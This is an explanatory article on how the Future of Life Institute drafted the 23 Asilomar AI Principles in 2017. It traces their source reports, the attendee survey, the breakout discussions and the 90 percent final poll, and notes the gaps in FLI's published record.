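# How the 23 Asilomar AI Principles were drafted and selected

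## What are the Asilomar AI Principles, and how were they made?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale risks, drew them up around a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. FLI condensed existing reports into a first list, revised it with help from the people it had invited, and kept only the statements that at least 90 percent of participants supported. The principles are not enforced, and Gizmodo Australia noted soon after publication that developers could violate them and "face no consequences". A California resolution proposed in June 2023, recorded in the policy archive AGORA as *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, supports the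 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy.

The conference, called Beneficial AI 2017, was FLI's second on the future of AI. The first, in Puerto Rico two years earlier, had led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the programme published a few days after the meeting by Ariel Conn, one of the local organisers, the conference followed a workshop for researchers with FLI grants and ran from the evening of 5 January to lunch on 8 January. The talks and panels on 6 January dealt mainly with economics. Those on 7 January covered human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and those on the morning of 8 January covered law, policy and ethics. Some accounts, including a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, give the dates as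 3 to 8 January because they include the workshop.

A scientific committee of seven organised the conference. Its members included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and the physicist Max Tegmark. The conference's sponsors included Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project. Many of the attendees were AI researchers from universities and companies, and others included economists, lawyers and philosophers.

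### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sorts the principles into three groups: research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18), and longer-term issues (19 to 23). Race Avoidance, a research principle, reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Failure Transparency, under ethics and values, reads, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Under Capability Caution, the first of the longer-term principles, the reason that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" is that there is no consensus.

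The table paraphrases the whole list.

| No. | Title | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research Goal | AI research should aim at beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| 2 | Research Funding | Investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including hard questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics and social studies |
| 3 | Science-Policy Link | AI researchers and policy-makers should keep up a constructive exchange |
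| 4 | Research Culture | Researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency |
| 5 | Race Avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety |
| 6 | Safety | Systems should be safe and secure throughout their working life, and verifiably so where that applies and is feasible |
| 7 | Failure Transparency | It should be possible to find out why a system caused harm |
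| 8 | Judicial Transparency | An autonomous system with a part in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit |
| 9 | Responsibility | Designers and builders of advanced systems have a stake in the moral implications of those systems, and a responsibility to shape them |
| 10 | Value Alignment | The design of highly autonomous systems should assure that their goals and behaviour align with human values |
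| 11 | Human Values | Systems should be compatible with human dignity, with people's rights and freedoms, and with the diversity of cultures |
| 12 | Personal Privacy | Individuals should have a right to see the data they produce and to decide what happens to it |
| 13 | Liberty and Privacy | The use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail liberty, real or perceived |
| 14 | Shared Benefit | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible |
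| 15 | Shared Prosperity | The wealth that AI creates should reach everyone |
| 16 | Human Control | People should determine whether, and in what way, AI systems take decisions for them, in pursuit of goals that people have set |
| 17 | Non-subversion | Power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should improve, not subvert, the civic processes on which a healthy society depends |
| 18 | AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
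| 19 | Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI |
| 20 | Importance | Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and calls for care and resources to match |
| 21 | Risks | Planning and mitigation must match the expected impact of the risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures must apply to systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth |
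| 23 | Common Good | Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all humanity, not one state or organisation |

The wording seems to have stayed the same since publication. James Grebey printed all 23 principles in an early Inverse article, *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, and his text matches FLI's present page apart from house style and a few typos. The California resolution, as LegiScan reproduces it, has the same text with one extra comma.

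### The sequence of stages

The fullest description of the seven-step procedure is *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the organisers, the Future of Life Institute.

1. FLI reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI (the source reports) and compiled a long list of the views in them.
2. FLI looked for overlaps and possible simplifications, and condensed the long list into a first set of candidate principles.
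3. Before the conference FLI sent the attendees a survey that asked for improvements and additional principles.
4. FLI worked the answers into a "significantly revised list" for use at the meeting.
5. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the candidate principles. They improved some, added several new ones and in several cases left competing versions of a single principle.
6. In a final poll FLI asked all the attendees how far they supported each version of each principle.
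7. FLI kept the 23 principles that had the support of at least 90 percent of participants. This is the 90 percent rule, though FLI does not spell out what counted as support.

New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* gives a different order, in which FLI questioned the attendees first and then built its list of potential points from their answers. FLI's account is more credible, since FLI ran the process and the magazine was summarizing it in two sentences. FLI's order also fits the impression of one attendee, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals that other groups had already published. However, Lin was describing how the result looked to him, and he does not claim to have seen the first list being made.

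Only the later steps can be dated even roughly. FLI places the review of reports "in planning the meeting" and the first survey "before the conference", but gives no month for either. Conn's programme lists breakout sessions from 1 to 3 p.m. on both 6 and 7 January, four hours in all, without naming their subject. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) connects breakout sessions with the principles, reporting that groups met during them to discuss "what basic principles we could all agree on". The workshop earlier in the week also had breakout sessions, but nothing connects them with the principles.

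The programme does not list the final poll. If the groups used both afternoons, the poll cannot have taken place before the afternoon of 7 January. FLI's account describes it as the second of two stages of feedback "in Asilomar", so it must also have taken place before participants left on 8 January. The account does not give the day or time of the poll, or how many participants answered.

### From the conference to publication

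FLI's account of the process is dated 18 January 2017, ten days after the conference ended. Outside attention began about two weeks later. The bibliography of *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists a Newsweek article of 31 January about Musk, Stephen Hawking and an AI arms race. The next day the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published a reply to the list, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). He called the principles "recently published" and argued that their two transparency clauses were much too narrow. FLI's newsletter of 2 February asked readers to join the thousands who had already signed.

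The principles page is dated 11 August 2017, but the list must have appeared earlier, because Hibbard was already discussing principles by number on 1 February. The August date probably marks a later edition of the page or its move to another part of the site. A chronology that relies on it puts publication half a year too late.

Signing was separate from the final poll. Anyone could sign the published list, and most signatories had not been at Asilomar. Gizmodo Australia counted nearly 2,300 endorsements, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Grebey, evidently writing a little later, counted 892 researchers and 1,445 others. FLI's own page now gives two conflicting totals, 5,720 at the top and, further down, 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all. The lower total looks like an old count that nobody updated. This suggests that FLI's pages mix text from different years,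 as does the page that is the main source for the drafting history.

### Two versions of FLI's account

FLI recounts the process in four paragraphs, followed by comments from nine researchers who signed the principles. The account is dated January, ten days after the conference, but at least part of it must have been written later, because its last paragraph describes the principles as having "since become one of the most influential sets of governance principles".

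Quotations from early 2017 confirm that the account was rewritten. Grebey quoted two sentences from FLI's website that are missing from the present account. The newsletter of 2 February quotes three more, which it attributes to "a recent post about the process involved in creating the Asilomar Principles". These five sentences are only part of the older text. An archived copy of the page from that winter, if one exists, would contain the rest.

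Some of the text cut from the page only conveyed the mood of the conference, which the organisers had called "extraordinarily inspiring", and a shared sense of mission. The older text said the people taking part in the transition to AI had "a huge responsibility and opportunity to shape it for the best", and the present one keeps the phrase but drops "huge". So whoever revised the page condensed the old text rather than starting afresh.

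The four paragraphs also omit earlier statements that affect how to read the list. The older text, which Grebey quotes, called the collection "by no means comprehensive" and "certainly open to differing interpretations". The organisers also wrote that the list "was signed by those wishing to associate their name with" it, which distinguished the signatories from the voters. They hoped, as quoted in the newsletter, that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion". The four paragraphs instead include a claim of influence and a statement that the principles guide FLI's own work, though a line above the researchers' comments still offers those comments as a way to start the discussion.

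The present account also describes the conference's purpose as discerning the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". The recovered sentences do not mention this purpose, which might be new or might come from a part of the old text that nobody quoted. The description of the stages might also be either new or taken from unquoted text, since none of the five sentences covers the source reports, the surveys or the groups.

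Grebey, New Atlas and Gizmodo Australia all reported the 90 percent rule in their first accounts of the list, so it was not a later embellishment. Gizmodo Australia added that discussions had often been contentious before a high level of consensus emerged, and that the organisers had meant to set a high bar. FLI's present account contains neither remark. Gizmodo may have taken them from the older text or from the two people it interviewed, Lin and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It introduced Aguirre as a participant, but he was also one of the local organisers, so much of this testimony also comes from the people who ran the process.

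The researchers' comments seem to be the oldest part of the page. The newsletter names nine interviewees, from Anca Dragan to Roman Yampolskiy, and the current page quotes the same nine in the same order.

### Missing documents

FLI's pages about the conference, the process and the principles do not include the long list of opinions that FLI compiled from the source reports, the first condensed list, the revised list that participants used at Asilomar, or the competing versions that went to the final poll. They also omit the forms for both surveys and the vote count for each version, which would be even more useful for studying the drafting. Web searches turn up no copies of any of these documents, though they may well exist in FLI's files. Without them, it is impossible to name any principle that failed the final poll or to say by how much any of the 23 passed.

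Most of what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published is commentary on the finished text. *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to 13 posts on particular themes and to 15 interviews. These show what individual researchers thought of the final wording, sometimes critically, but interviews recorded after the vote are weak evidence about what happened before it. The conference talks are better documented. FLI posted videos and slides of many of them, but only with each speaker's approval, under an informal confidentiality rule that Conn calls the "FrieNDA". This material covers the plenary sessions, not the breakout groups.

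"Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI", which the wiki's bibliography lists, may fill part of the gap with an independent eyewitness account. Scott Alexander published it on his blog Slate Star Codex on 7 February 2017, within a month of the meeting.

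## How were existing reports turned into a first list?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the first two steps, reviewing source reports and condensing the long list, in two sentences. The organisers write only that they "attempted to distill" the list by looking for overlap and ways to simplify.

The entries on the long list were views, so someone at FLI had to break each report into separate statements before comparing them. FLI does not say who did this, how many reports they read or how long the list became. It also does not say how the organisers handled overlap between reports. They may have merged statements that made the same point and kept every other view, or they may have kept only the views that several reports shared. FLI's description fits both methods, though they would produce very different lists.

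### Which reports FLI probably read

FLI's current account does not name any source reports, though the lost part of the 2017 text may have. The best available evidence comes from a participant and a journalist.

FLI's sources probably included reports from Stanford, the IEEE and the White House, though this is undocumented. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who attended the conference, told Conn that FLI was doing more than putting out "another set of principles like Stanford did or IEEE or the White House". Gizmodo's article on the principles had already named the same three bodies as the sources of earlier guidelines that were "either too narrow in scope, or far too generalised". The two accounts are not independent, because Gizmodo interviewed Lin, and both he and the journalist may have taken the names from FLI's own 2017 text. Neither says outright that FLI reviewed the three bodies' reports.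 However, all three published on AI in the last four months of 2016, so anyone collecting such reports for a conference in January 2017 would have had trouble missing them.

Stanford's report came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired its standing committee and first study panel, call AI100 a "century-long periodic assessment" of the field and its influence on people, communities and society. The project began in December 2014 and issued its first report in September 2016. According to AIhub's *One hundred year study on artificial intelligence (AI100)* (2021), its goals include "assessments, recommendations and guidance on proactive efforts", and the report was partly meant to counter hype with insights from people who work closely in the field. The study panel produced the report, though Gizmodo credits the guidelines to the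 standing committee.

In October 2016, the White House published two reports from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the executive branch coordinates science policy. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* surveys the state of AI, its applications and the questions it raises for society and public policy, and recommends specific actions to federal agencies and others. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* sets objectives for federally funded research. It contains seven strategies, on subjects from long-term investment to shared datasets, and two recommendations, which are to develop a framework for carrying out the plan and to study how the country can sustain its AI research workforce.

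IEEE, a professional organisation of engineers with more than 400,000 members, published *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public discussion of how to align AI with moral values and human wellbeing. More than a hundred people contributed. Its eight committees each listed "issues", many phrased as questions, with "candidate recommendations". IEEE invited comments until 6 March 2017 and planned a second version for that autumn.

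IEEE's report is the hardest of the four to fit into FLI's sequence because it was published only 23 days before the conference opened on the evening of 5 January. In that time FLI would have had to read well over a hundred pages, add the report's views to the long list, condense the list, survey the attendees and revise the list again. The organisers could have managed this if they worked fast over Christmas or had seen a draft. They could also have added IEEE's ideas later, while revising. The Stanford and White House reports had been out for more than two months, so FLI would have had enough time to use them in the first stage.

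FLI may also have used reports that neither Lin nor Gizmodo mentions. The Future of Humanity Institute noted after the Asilomar conference that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors had recently published technical reports on policy desiderata, openness in AI development and race dynamics in AI research. Those subjects are close to the principles on research culture, race avoidance and the common good. FLI also had two open letters of its own from the time of the Puerto Rico conference. The letter on autonomous weapons is a more obvious precursor to principle 18, which opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, than any of the 2016 reports.

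Lin's phrase "another set of principles" obscures how much the existing reports differed in form. Stanford's panel wrote an assessment, the Council wrote research priorities and tasks for government agencies, and IEEE's committees wrote questions with provisional answers. Only IEEE had a chapter of general principles. To compare these texts, FLI had to restate their contents in one form, and nearly all the final principles are sentences with "should" or "must" in them. Restating a research priority as a duty changes its meaning, and so does answering a question that IEEE had left open.

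### Three principles traced back

FLI has not documented a link between any source report and any principle, so the following links are inferred from similar wording. Attendees also had two chances to change the text after FLI finished its first list, so a phrase that resembles a report may have come from their changes instead.

The closest match is for principle 12, Personal Privacy, which gives people the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate". IEEE's committee on personal data wrote that individuals need to "define, access, and manage their personal data". Both texts use "access" and "manage" in the same order, and the committee also discussed what control over personal data means. The principle justifies the right by the power of AI systems to analyse data, and the committee similarly warned that others can draw unwelcome inferences from data that seem trivial to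 share. But IEEE described a need rather than a right, and the principle omits "define". The resemblance is good evidence of shared ideas but weaker evidence of borrowing, because "access" and "control" are common terms in writing about privacy and FLI had less time to read IEEE's report than any of the others.

The link is looser for principle 7, Failure Transparency, under which it should be "possible to ascertain why" a system caused harm. IEEE's committee on general principles asked, "How can we ensure that AI/AS [artificial intelligence and autonomous systems] are transparent?" In *General Principles*, under the heading of responsibility, the committee also wrote that the general public often cannot discern the programming and output of these systems. IEEE's committee on autonomous weapons recommended "audit trails guaranteeing accountability". FLI's principle could take its breadth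 from the question about transparency and its concern with reconstructing events from the audit trails. It is narrower than IEEE's question in one respect, since it applies only after a system has caused harm.

Research Funding, principle 2, seems to owe more to the White House. Under the principle, investment in AI should be accompanied by research on "thorny questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics, and social studies". The Council's third strategy includes the sentence "Research is needed to understand the ethical, legal, and social implications of AI". Its fourth strategy, on safety and security, matches the principle's first example question, about systems that do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked. The Council had also promised a further report on automation and jobs, the subject of another example question.

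The Council was setting priorities for public money, though, while the principle covers investment in AI in general. FLI also had a closer model in the grants it was already giving for AI research, so it would probably have proposed the principle even if the White House had published nothing.

### Where recursive self-improvement came from

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that recursively improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Recursive self-improvement means a system improves its own design, then uses the improved design to make the next improvement, and so on. This is one of the most specific of the 23 principles, and a reader might not expect to find it in a government report.

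The closest precedents are in the White House reports. The Council's introduction to the strategic plan recalls the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where the field's founders imagined machines that would "improve themselves", though as an ambition rather than a warning. The plan's fourth strategy appears to mention recursive self-improvement by name as a subject for safety research. If so, it is a direct precedent from three months before Asilomar. The Council's companion report also discusses the longer term. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the report's advice on "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". That advice covers only research, so someone still had to add the demand for strict control.

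IEEE's report has a chapter on artificial general intelligence (highly capable AI not limited to particular tasks) and superintelligence. In its summary, the committee warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that developers may find it difficult to add safety to such systems later. Both warnings support a principle like number 22, though none of the four issues in the summary is about systems that improve themselves.

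The idea is also far older than these reports. Garbowski (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, traces the ethics of AI to sources including science fiction, government policy, and philosophy and futurology. Under the last of these he cites I. J. Good's 1965 essay on a coming "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. The subject also came up at the workshop. The programme published by the Future of Life Institute (2017) lists a session on 4 January in which researchers with FLI grants spoke on verification, safe self-modification and complexity. The session ended with a panel called "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", about how quickly AI might pull ahead of human abilities.

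The panel cannot have been a source for the first list, because FLI had already revised the list by then. But it does show that FLI didn't need a White House report to think of the topic. The principle could have come from the source reports, the organisers' own interests, an answer to the pre-conference survey or a breakout group. The organisers' interests seem the most likely source, perhaps supported by the Council's plan, but the public record doesn't rule out the others.

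### "Something like a meta-analysis"

Lin used this phrase to explain why he had signed. He said that several groups had published principles in the previous year and that the field now needed "someone to consolidate these principles and arrive at a best-of-breed set". In medicine and the social sciences, a meta-analysis is a statistical method that combines the results of studies measuring the same effect into one estimate, weighting each result, usually according to its precision. The term cannot apply literally to FLI's reports, which contained opinions about policy and had no common quantity to estimate, and Lin acknowledged this with the words "something like".

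A fairer comparison is with a systematic synthesis, in which researchers sort statements from many documents into themes. The value of a synthesis depends on whether others can repeat it, so researchers publish their rules along with their results.

| Element | What a systematic synthesis publishes | What FLI published |
|---|---|---|
| Search rule | Where the researchers looked, which terms they used and up to what date | The subject only: "reports on the opportunities and threats created by AI" |
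| Inclusion rule | The conditions a document had to meet, and a list of the documents that met them | Neither the conditions nor the list |
| Coding scheme | The themes, and the test for deciding that two statements belong to the same one | A statement that FLI looked for overlap and simplification |
| Results | Which documents support which theme | The final principles, without the long list or the first condensed list |

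The groups behind the likely source reports were more open about their own procedures. The Council listed the inputs to its strategic plan, including a request for public comment and a survey of spending by federal agencies, and named the people who helped write and review it. IEEE explained how anyone could submit comments and promised to publish them by 10 April 2017. Grosz and Stone later wrote an article about the decisions and process behind the first AI100 report.

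FLI never claimed to have carried out a systematic review. It was preparing a discussion, and the attendees were going to rewrite the list anyway. Few conference organisers publish a search protocol for their background papers. The missing information matters mainly to people who read the principles as a digest of expert opinion at the time, as Gizmodo did when it wrote that they "pooled together much of the current thinking". FLI's description supports the claim that the organisers began with what others had written, but readers can't judge from it how much the organisers read or how faithfully the list reflects what they read.

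Lin was right that FLI built on published proposals, but "best-of-breed" is a poor description of the method. FLI looked for overlap, which shows only which proposals recur. Choosing the best ones would have required comparing the arguments for them.

### What a search for overlap favours

If FLI kept only the views that appeared in at least two reports, it would have kept a view that two reports mentioned in passing but dropped one that a single report defended over ten pages, because the filter didn't account for the quality of the arguments. For instance, IEEE's committee on embedding values in AI systems listed third-party evaluation of a system's value alignment among its issues. If no other report included it, the filter would have removed it before any attendee saw the list.

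Counting also assumes the reports are independent, and some were not. The same Council issued both White House reports in the same month, after the same public request for comment. A theme in both would count twice, the same as a theme that Stanford's panel and IEEE's committees had each arrived at separately. MIRI had sent the White House a submission, and people from MIRI spoke at the workshop before the Asilomar conference. An opinion held at MIRI could therefore have reached FLI through both a report and an attendee, and looked like agreement between two sources.

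The result also depends on how broadly FLI defined a theme. A collector might find "AI should be transparent" in almost every report, but audit trails for autonomous weapons in only one. The commentary *Research Principles* compares the Asilomar principle on beneficial intelligence with IEEE's first general principle, "Human Benefit", and finds them slightly different because the Asilomar text does not mention benefit to humans. Some collectors would count the two as an overlap and others would not. Broad themes produce more overlaps, so a collector looking for overlap will tend to choose broad statements, even before anyone simplifies the wording.

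The method still suited one of FLI's stated aims, which was to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. How often a view recurs across reports is relevant evidence of that, whatever the merits of the arguments for it. If the organisers only merged duplicates, the bias against views from a single report would be much smaller, since those views would have stayed on the list.

Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, could help show how strictly FLI filtered the source reports. If only one report mentioned the topic and the first condensed list still included it, the filter cannot have been strict. If the first list left it out, an attendee must have proposed it later. The pre-conference survey was attendees' first chance to restore views that the synthesis had dropped.

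## What happened to the list in the surveys and group discussions?

After the Future of Life Institute (FLI) condensed the source reports into a list, the list went through three more rounds: a pre-conference survey, breakout groups at Asilomar and a final poll. FLI is the only first-hand source for the survey and the poll. Two attendees have also described the breakout groups, and one, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote about his own table in some detail.

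### The pre-conference survey

FLI sent this survey to the people coming to the conference. It describes its AI conferences as "invite-only", so the organisers had chosen everyone who could comment on the list, from the survey to the final poll. FLI does not say how many people received the survey. The best guide is Conn's programme, which names 156 people in the group photograph's caption and a list of those missing from it, and marks one more face with a question mark. The 156 include FLI's nine local organisers, and some of the others may have come only for the workshop or for a single day.

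The survey asked for improvements to the candidate principles and for additional ones. FLI mentions no question about which principles to drop or which mattered most, though attendees could have volunteered an opinion on either. FLI then used the answers to produce what it calls a "significantly revised list". The organisers must have done this themselves, and it took a lot of judgement. If one attendee wanted a sentence stronger and another wanted it weaker, they had to choose. At Asilomar such disagreements produced competing versions, but FLI mentions none at this earlier stage, so the organisers probably settled any disagreements on their own. FLI does not say whether it showed attendees each other's answers. If it did not, they could not judge how well the revised list reflected what people had asked for.

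FLI writes that it "extensively surveyed attendees", which could mean it asked many questions or reached many people. It doesn't say how many replies or suggestions it received, or how many candidate principles there were before or after the revision. The number of replies matters most because if only 40 of the 156 attendees answered, about a quarter of them would have revised the list for everyone else.

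This round had one advantage over the group discussions. People presumably answered alone and in writing, so a forceful speaker or eminent colleague could not sway them on the spot.

### The tables at lunch

The Future of Life Institute says that small breakout groups at Asilomar discussed the principles and "produced detailed feedback". It does not say how many groups there were, how large they were or who was in them.

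The only close description of a group at work is in Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on Slate Star Codex. He had told the organisers that he was unqualified to attend, and they had assured him that they wanted people from diverse fields. The last of his ten numbered impressions concerns a "lunch session" where attendees were to discuss the principles, perhaps reword them, and decide which ones they supported. Most of the principles struck him as "generic platitudes", such as a belief that the benefits of AI should go to everybody, which resembles the published principles on shared benefit and shared prosperity. He found it "hilarious" to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate such statements, and compared the scene to a sensory deprivation tank, where people begin to hallucinate because their senses have too little stimulation.

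A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's table. He explained the moral principles behind each suggestion, encouraged the group to debate them reasonably, and then led the table to "what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer". Alexander does not say what the answer was, which candidate principles the table changed, or whether anyone disagreed.

Everything he writes about other tables is second-hand. He gathered from a couple of friends who had sat elsewhere that people's reactions ranged from rolling their eyes at the project to getting "really emotionally invested in it". His girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows", which she may have seen at her own table or heard from someone else. The evidence for angry tables is therefore one remark, which he repeated a month later in a post written partly for laughs. Gizmodo Australia also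 reported, in milder terms, that discussions were often contentious, but it did not specify whether the arguments took place in the groups or in the plenary sessions.

Andrew Maynard, whom Conn lists among the participants, shared Alexander's low opinion of the content. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, published in the Guardian on 1 February 2017, less than a week before Alexander's post, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) wrote that the list contained "good stuff" but was "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". They were judging the finished text, while Alexander was judging the drafts. If both were right, the groups did not make the list much less bland.

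Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, remembered the discussions more fondly. He told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that in "lunch time discussions" the reaction to most principles was "well of course this sounds good", and that his group had modified some of them. Selman was on the conference's scientific committee, so he had reasons to speak well of it. Both he and Alexander recalled statements that were hard to oppose, but Selman took this as a sign of agreement, while Alexander took it as a sign that the statements were empty.

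### How much time the groups had

Alexander and Selman both say the discussions took place at lunch, but the programme lists the breakout sessions for the two hours after lunch on both days. The groups may have started over the meal and continued afterwards, or both men may have used "lunch" loosely. Selman's plural "discussions" fits a process that ran over two days.

How long the groups had affects how closely they could have examined the text. A table working through 23 candidate principles would have had less than three minutes for each in a single lunch hour, or a little over ten in the two afternoon sessions together. The real list may have been longer or shorter, since the groups added to it and the final poll removed an unknown number. In ten minutes a table could argue about a word but hardly settle what a term like "human values" refers to. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who compared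 FLI's work to a meta-analysis, told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about "what these human values are".

The groups also met before much of the conference. The session on superintelligence began at 3 p.m. on 7 January, just after the second set of breakout sessions, and the panels on policy, law and ethics took place the next morning. Attendees who came early for the workshop had heard talks on governance and ethics on 5 January, but the rest discussed candidate principles on these subjects before hearing the speakers on them. They could still have changed their minds before the final poll, depending on when FLI held it, but FLI describes no further rewording.

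### How competing versions arose

The groups seem to have worked in parallel, each with the same revised list. When two groups rewrote the same candidate principle differently, FLI put both wordings to the final poll. FLI says this happened "in several cases" but does not say which principles were involved or how many versions each had.

The poll may never have offered the wording that most attendees would have preferred. Later remarks about principle 10, Value Alignment, illustrate how this could have happened. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Conn (2017), in *Toby Walsh Interview*, that he would remove the word "highly" from "highly autonomous AI systems". Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in machine learning, told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that "assured" was perhaps too strong. Nobody has reported that either man raised the point at his table. But if one table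 had removed "highly" and another had softened "assured", the poll could have offered the original and the two amended texts. It would have included a text with both changes only if someone had thought to write one. With three independent changes, there would have been eight possible wordings.

A drafting committee could have solved this problem by combining the amendments before the poll. FLI does not mention one, though the organisers may have tidied the results themselves. The word "several" suggests that something kept the number of versions down. If 150 people had sat at tables of ten, fifteen tables would have rewritten the same list, and most principles would surely have ended up with competing versions. Perhaps the tables accepted most of the wording as it stood, which is how Selman remembered it, or perhaps each table took only part of the list. FLI may also have merged versions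 that were nearly the same, in which case the organisers would have decided which differences were large enough for the attendees to vote on.

FLI says that the groups produced several new principles, but does not identify them. Unless FLI circulated the first day's results before the second day, most attendees outside the table that wrote a new principle would have first seen it in the final poll. Attendees had longer to examine the candidate principles from the source reports, which they had already seen in the survey and again at the tables.

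The three rounds also differed in what participants could do to the list.

| Round | Reword | Add | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conference survey | Yes, by suggestions that FLI then edited | Yes | FLI mentions no question about this |
| Breakout groups | Yes | Yes | Alexander's table could decide which principles it did not support, but FLI mentions no removals |
| Final poll | No, attendees could only judge the versions on offer | No | Yes, by withholding support |

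Until the final poll, FLI's procedure asked participants to suggest additional principles and gave them little opportunity to remove any. Walsh thought the published list had "a little too many principles" and that some applied to research in general. An attendee with that view could have said so in the survey or at a table, but one table's refusal to support a candidate principle would not necessarily have removed it from the list. FLI could have deleted principles itself while revising, but it doesn't say whether it did.

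### What a moderator could change

FLI does not mention moderators, and Alexander mentions only his own. If the other tables had them too, the moderators probably varied a great deal in skill. Alexander was so impressed by his that he planned to order more of the man's books. A table with such a moderator could agree because the arguments were clear, or because an expert on ethics had led less confident people to his own conclusion. Alexander's phrase, "led us to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer", is consistent with both explanations, and FLI would have received the same feedback either way.

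A group that could not agree might have sent back two wordings, or none, only because nobody kept the discussion in order. A principle with competing versions was therefore not necessarily more controversial than the others.

Seating could have had a similar effect. The workshop programme includes a sign-up for breakout sessions, but the conference programme does not, and nobody has explained how the seating was decided. Alexander's friends were "all sitting at different tables", which could mean that the organisers mixed people up on purpose. But if attendees chose their own seats, those who already agreed may have sat together and made amendments that a more mixed group would have resisted.

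### The final poll

This poll was the only round at Asilomar in which everyone answered the same questions. It corrected for some of the chance effects of who sat at which table, because a wording that suited only one table would have failed among all the attendees. But nobody could propose a new wording at this point. Unless the form had room for comments, an attendee who would have accepted a principle with one word changed could only withhold support, just like an attendee who rejected it outright.

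The poll also measured support for each principle separately, and in FLI's account attendees did not rank the principles in any round. Someone who thought one principle vital and another merely harmless could support both, and the results would not show the difference. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because some of the principles seemed to him much more important than others and the list did not reflect this.

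The Future of Life Institute has not published how many versions were in the poll or how many principles failed it. After publishing the principles, it opened moderated discussion pages on them and invited disagreement, but this discussion came too late to affect the list.

### The rule against attributing remarks

Alexander wrote that the conference's policy discouraged "any kind of blow-by-blow description of who said what", so that people would not worry about how others might report their remarks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that the Chatham House Rule had guaranteed "an atmosphere of freedom". Under that rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Both men were probably describing the "FrieNDA", Conn's pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), though Alexander described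 a looser policy.

The organisers had good reason to want such a rule, because many attendees worked for competing companies and AI safety was still an awkward subject for some academics. Alexander reported that one of the best received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on it. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. People in that position would presumably speak more openly in a group discussion if they knew that nobody would quote them.

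The rule also made objections hard to trace. Alexander did not name his moderator, even in a post that praised him. Readers tried to guess who it was in the comments. One of them found no Harvard philosophy professor among the participants' biographies and suggested Joshua Greene, who studies moral judgement in Harvard's psychology department. *Josh Greene*, a profile from a Harvard student group, also applies Alexander's passage to him and corrects "philosophy professor" with a note that he had moved to psychology. Greene has a doctorate in philosophy and is on Conn's list of participants, so the identification is very likely right. He did not mention a table when he later told Conn (2017), in *Joshua Greene Interview*, that the challenge in drafting the principles was to make them general enough for some agreement without leaving them "completely empty".

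A popular moderator's name was easy to find, but the people who argued against a candidate principle and lost have not been identified, and neither have their arguments. Institutions that took part have been just as vague. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced that its researchers and advisers had "helped develop and agree" the principles, but did not say which principles they had worked on or at what stage (CSER, 2017).

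The Chatham House Rule does not explain why the drafts and vote counts are missing, however. It protects speakers' identities, and a list of competing versions with the support for each would identify nobody. FLI could therefore have published one, unless the understanding at Asilomar was stricter than Yampolskiy described.

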